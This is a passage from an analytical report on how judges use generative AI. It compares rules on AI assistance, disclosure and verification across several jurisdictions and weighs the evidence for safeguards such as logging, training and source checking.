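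Jones did not find that Rodriguez had misused AI, and her legal analysis doesn't depend on the footnote. Its placement was unfair all the same, because it invited readers to connect "shoddy" work with AI when the court did not know whether he had used AI in the case. It also gives other judges a reason to keep quiet. A judge who cares only about reputation will disclose AI use if:

chance of discovery × damage from being found out > damage from disclosing

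Suppose being found out using AI would damage a judge five times as much as disclosing it. A judge concerned only with limiting that damage would disclose only if the chance of discovery were above 20%. Parties rarely learn how chambers produced a ruling, so for careful users the chance is probably much lower.

Rodriguez continued to discuss his use of AI after the footnote. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reports that he now sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well. In *Judging AI*, he had written that he did not use generative AI to draft orders at the time. Outsiders can see this change only because he described his practice both times.

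### What the rules allow and require

Courts broadly agree that AI may assist judges but not decide for them. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, for instance, Canada's guidelines direct that judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI. The rules differ much more on legal research and disclosure.

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to its courts on 31 July 2025, eight days after judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew faulty rulings. A task force had begun work on it earlier in the year. FedScoop reports that the guidance permits AI use and covers security and procurement. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said in a letter to Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and asks users to verify AI output. The guidance leaves courts to write their own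 policies, which helps explain why practice varies so much between judges' chambers.

New York's policy is stricter. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes an interim policy that took effect in October 2025 and binds all judges and court staff. They may use only approved generative AI products, and everyone with computer access must take training. The first approved list included ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Chat, even though the policy describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing. Under the policy, approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task, but a busy clerk could easily miss this distinction.

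Guidance in England and Wales accepts AI for summaries and administrative tasks but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. An earlier version, quoted in Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*, called chatbots "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify", but said they could help a judge retrieve something the judge would recognise as correct. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal did this in 2023, when he put ChatGPT's summary of an area of law into a judgment because he already knew the answer. The rule is sensible, but it excludes questions the judge can't already answer, which are the ones where a judge most wants help. The guidance also discourages legal research, the most common use of AI among the federal judges in the American survey.

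Irish judges have similar guidelines. The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges* (2025) reports that judges must independently check any chatbot output before relying on it. Pinsent Masons' *Ireland's Judicial Council publishes AI guidelines* adds that they should not use such tools for work on personal devices. Suttle notes that the guidelines caution against relying on AI for legal analysis.

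Ireland now seems to expect more openness from litigants than from judges. Since a Court of Appeal decision in March 2026, lawyers and people representing themselves apparently have to tell the court and the other side when they use AI for research, according to Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI*. Courts have to rely on what litigants file, which partly justifies the difference, but a false citation does more damage in a ruling than in a brief.

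Colombia's Constitutional Court held in decision T-323 of 2024 that judges must disclose their use of AI, verify its output and not let it replace their own reasoning. The case began in January 2023, when a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's insurer should waive fees for therapy and quoted the answers in his ruling. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. Pakistan's Supreme Court, in a 2025 ruling, accepted AI as an aid to research and drafting but left the decision to the judge and recommended that the judiciary draw up guidelines.

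The EU's AI Act regulates AI products as well as the people who use them. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. This classification has exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for improving work that a person has already completed, so it may not cover a tool that only polishes a judge's own prose. It may also not cover a general chatbot that a judge uses privately, because the provider did not intend it for courts.

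The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Courts that use such systems must assign trained people to oversee them and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

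| Rules | Tasks | Disclosure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Use allowed, with caution about core judicial functions | Users should consider it | The user, plus any local policy |
| New York | Assistance only, with approved tools | Not among the policy's main requirements | The user; supervisors may ban a tool for a task |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administration, not legal research or analysis | Judges need not generally describe preparatory work (2023 version) | The judge |
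| Ireland | Some support, with caution about legal analysis | The new duty applies to litigants | The judge |
| Colombia | Support that does not replace the judge's reasoning | Required | The judge |
| Pakistan | Research and drafting support | Left to future guidelines | The judge |
| EU AI Act | Assistance allowed under high-risk rules | Courts must inform people when a system helps make decisions about them | The provider, trained staff and regulators |

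In nearly every row of the table, the person who checks the output is the one who saved time by using the tool. Brazil's national resolution lets judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, but it also requires the court's internal system to automatically log its use for monitoring and possible audits.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Rules can reduce errors only if they change what a judge sees or does, or what others can discover afterwards. Most safeguards have at best indirect experimental support, and outsiders often can't tell whether a judge has followed them.

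| Safeguard | What it acts on | Experimental support | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before consulting AI | Anchoring | Mixed, and not from judges | Nothing, unless the judge keeps a dated note |
| Checking sources | False citations and quotations | Source links helped, but few people opened them | Whether the citations are right, not whether the judge read them |
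| Training | Which tasks people give to AI | It changed what Pakistani judges asked for; no test of whether they caught more errors | Attendance |
| Logging | Later investigation, and perhaps care at the time | Indirect, from research on accountability | What someone typed and received |
| Disclosure | Scrutiny by the parties | None on accuracy; some studies found a loss of acceptance | That the judge made a statement, not that it is complete |

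Colombia's ruling and Rodriguez's account both treat deciding before consulting AI as important, but both depend largely on what the judge reports. For better evidence, the judge could write a short note before opening the tool, recording a provisional outcome and the main reason for it, and the court's system could date and seal it. Courts could also use these notes to count how often judges changed their minds after seeing AI advice. But the notes would add work to every case, and judges might start writing them to protect themselves.

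Checking sources remains essential because even specialised legal products make mistakes. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies told him that their tools have improved significantly since then. However, requiring users to verify everything does not give them time to do it. Wingate's new procedure, with its second clerk and printed cases, is stronger, but it does not guard against the tool missing a precedent.

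New York's compulsory training is better than leaving judges to teach themselves, but attendance is a poor measure of skill. The trained doctors in the Pakistani medical trial still scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors. To find out which errors judges miss, courts could end each course with a test in which judges review an AI draft, written for a closed case, that contains a false quotation, misreads one precedent and omits another.

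Logs are the most useful safeguard after something has gone wrong. With a log, the Fifth Circuit might have learned what Perplexity told Wingate's clerk and what the clerk did with it. A log could also make people more careful, as accountability did in the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But a log also records a judge's questions, which reveal doubts and half-formed views that courts normally keep private. Court leaders who can read those questions can put pressure on judges, as the alerts to supervisors in China may already do. Access would need to be limited, for example to cases where a party has shown that an order contains invented material.

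Disclosure helps the parties most when it is specific. If a judge writes that "AI produced the first draft of the statement of facts", the losing side knows where to look. "The court used AI" could describe a spelling check or a complete draft, and it would soon appear in so many orders that nobody would read it. A rule requiring specific disclosure would also spread the reputational harm across all judges, instead of leaving it to those who volunteer the information, like Rodriguez. It would still depend on judges being honest and knowing what their staff had done.

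Lists of approved AI tools mainly protect confidential information. They would do more for accuracy if courts tested each tool on legal tasks before approving it. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose that the judiciary run its own secure environment to test leading models. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, told Wu that his court is trying out AI tools on both old and active cases. Old cases are especially useful because the court can compare the tool's output with a decision a judge made without it.

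Testing a product does not show how judges will use it. Some of the UK judges suggested giving AI to a random half of judges and comparing the two groups' appeal rates, though one joked that collecting enough data would take 500 years. The trial in Pakistan compared appeal rates in far less time, but it did not test whether the judges could spot a bad answer, which almost all of these rules rely on them to do.
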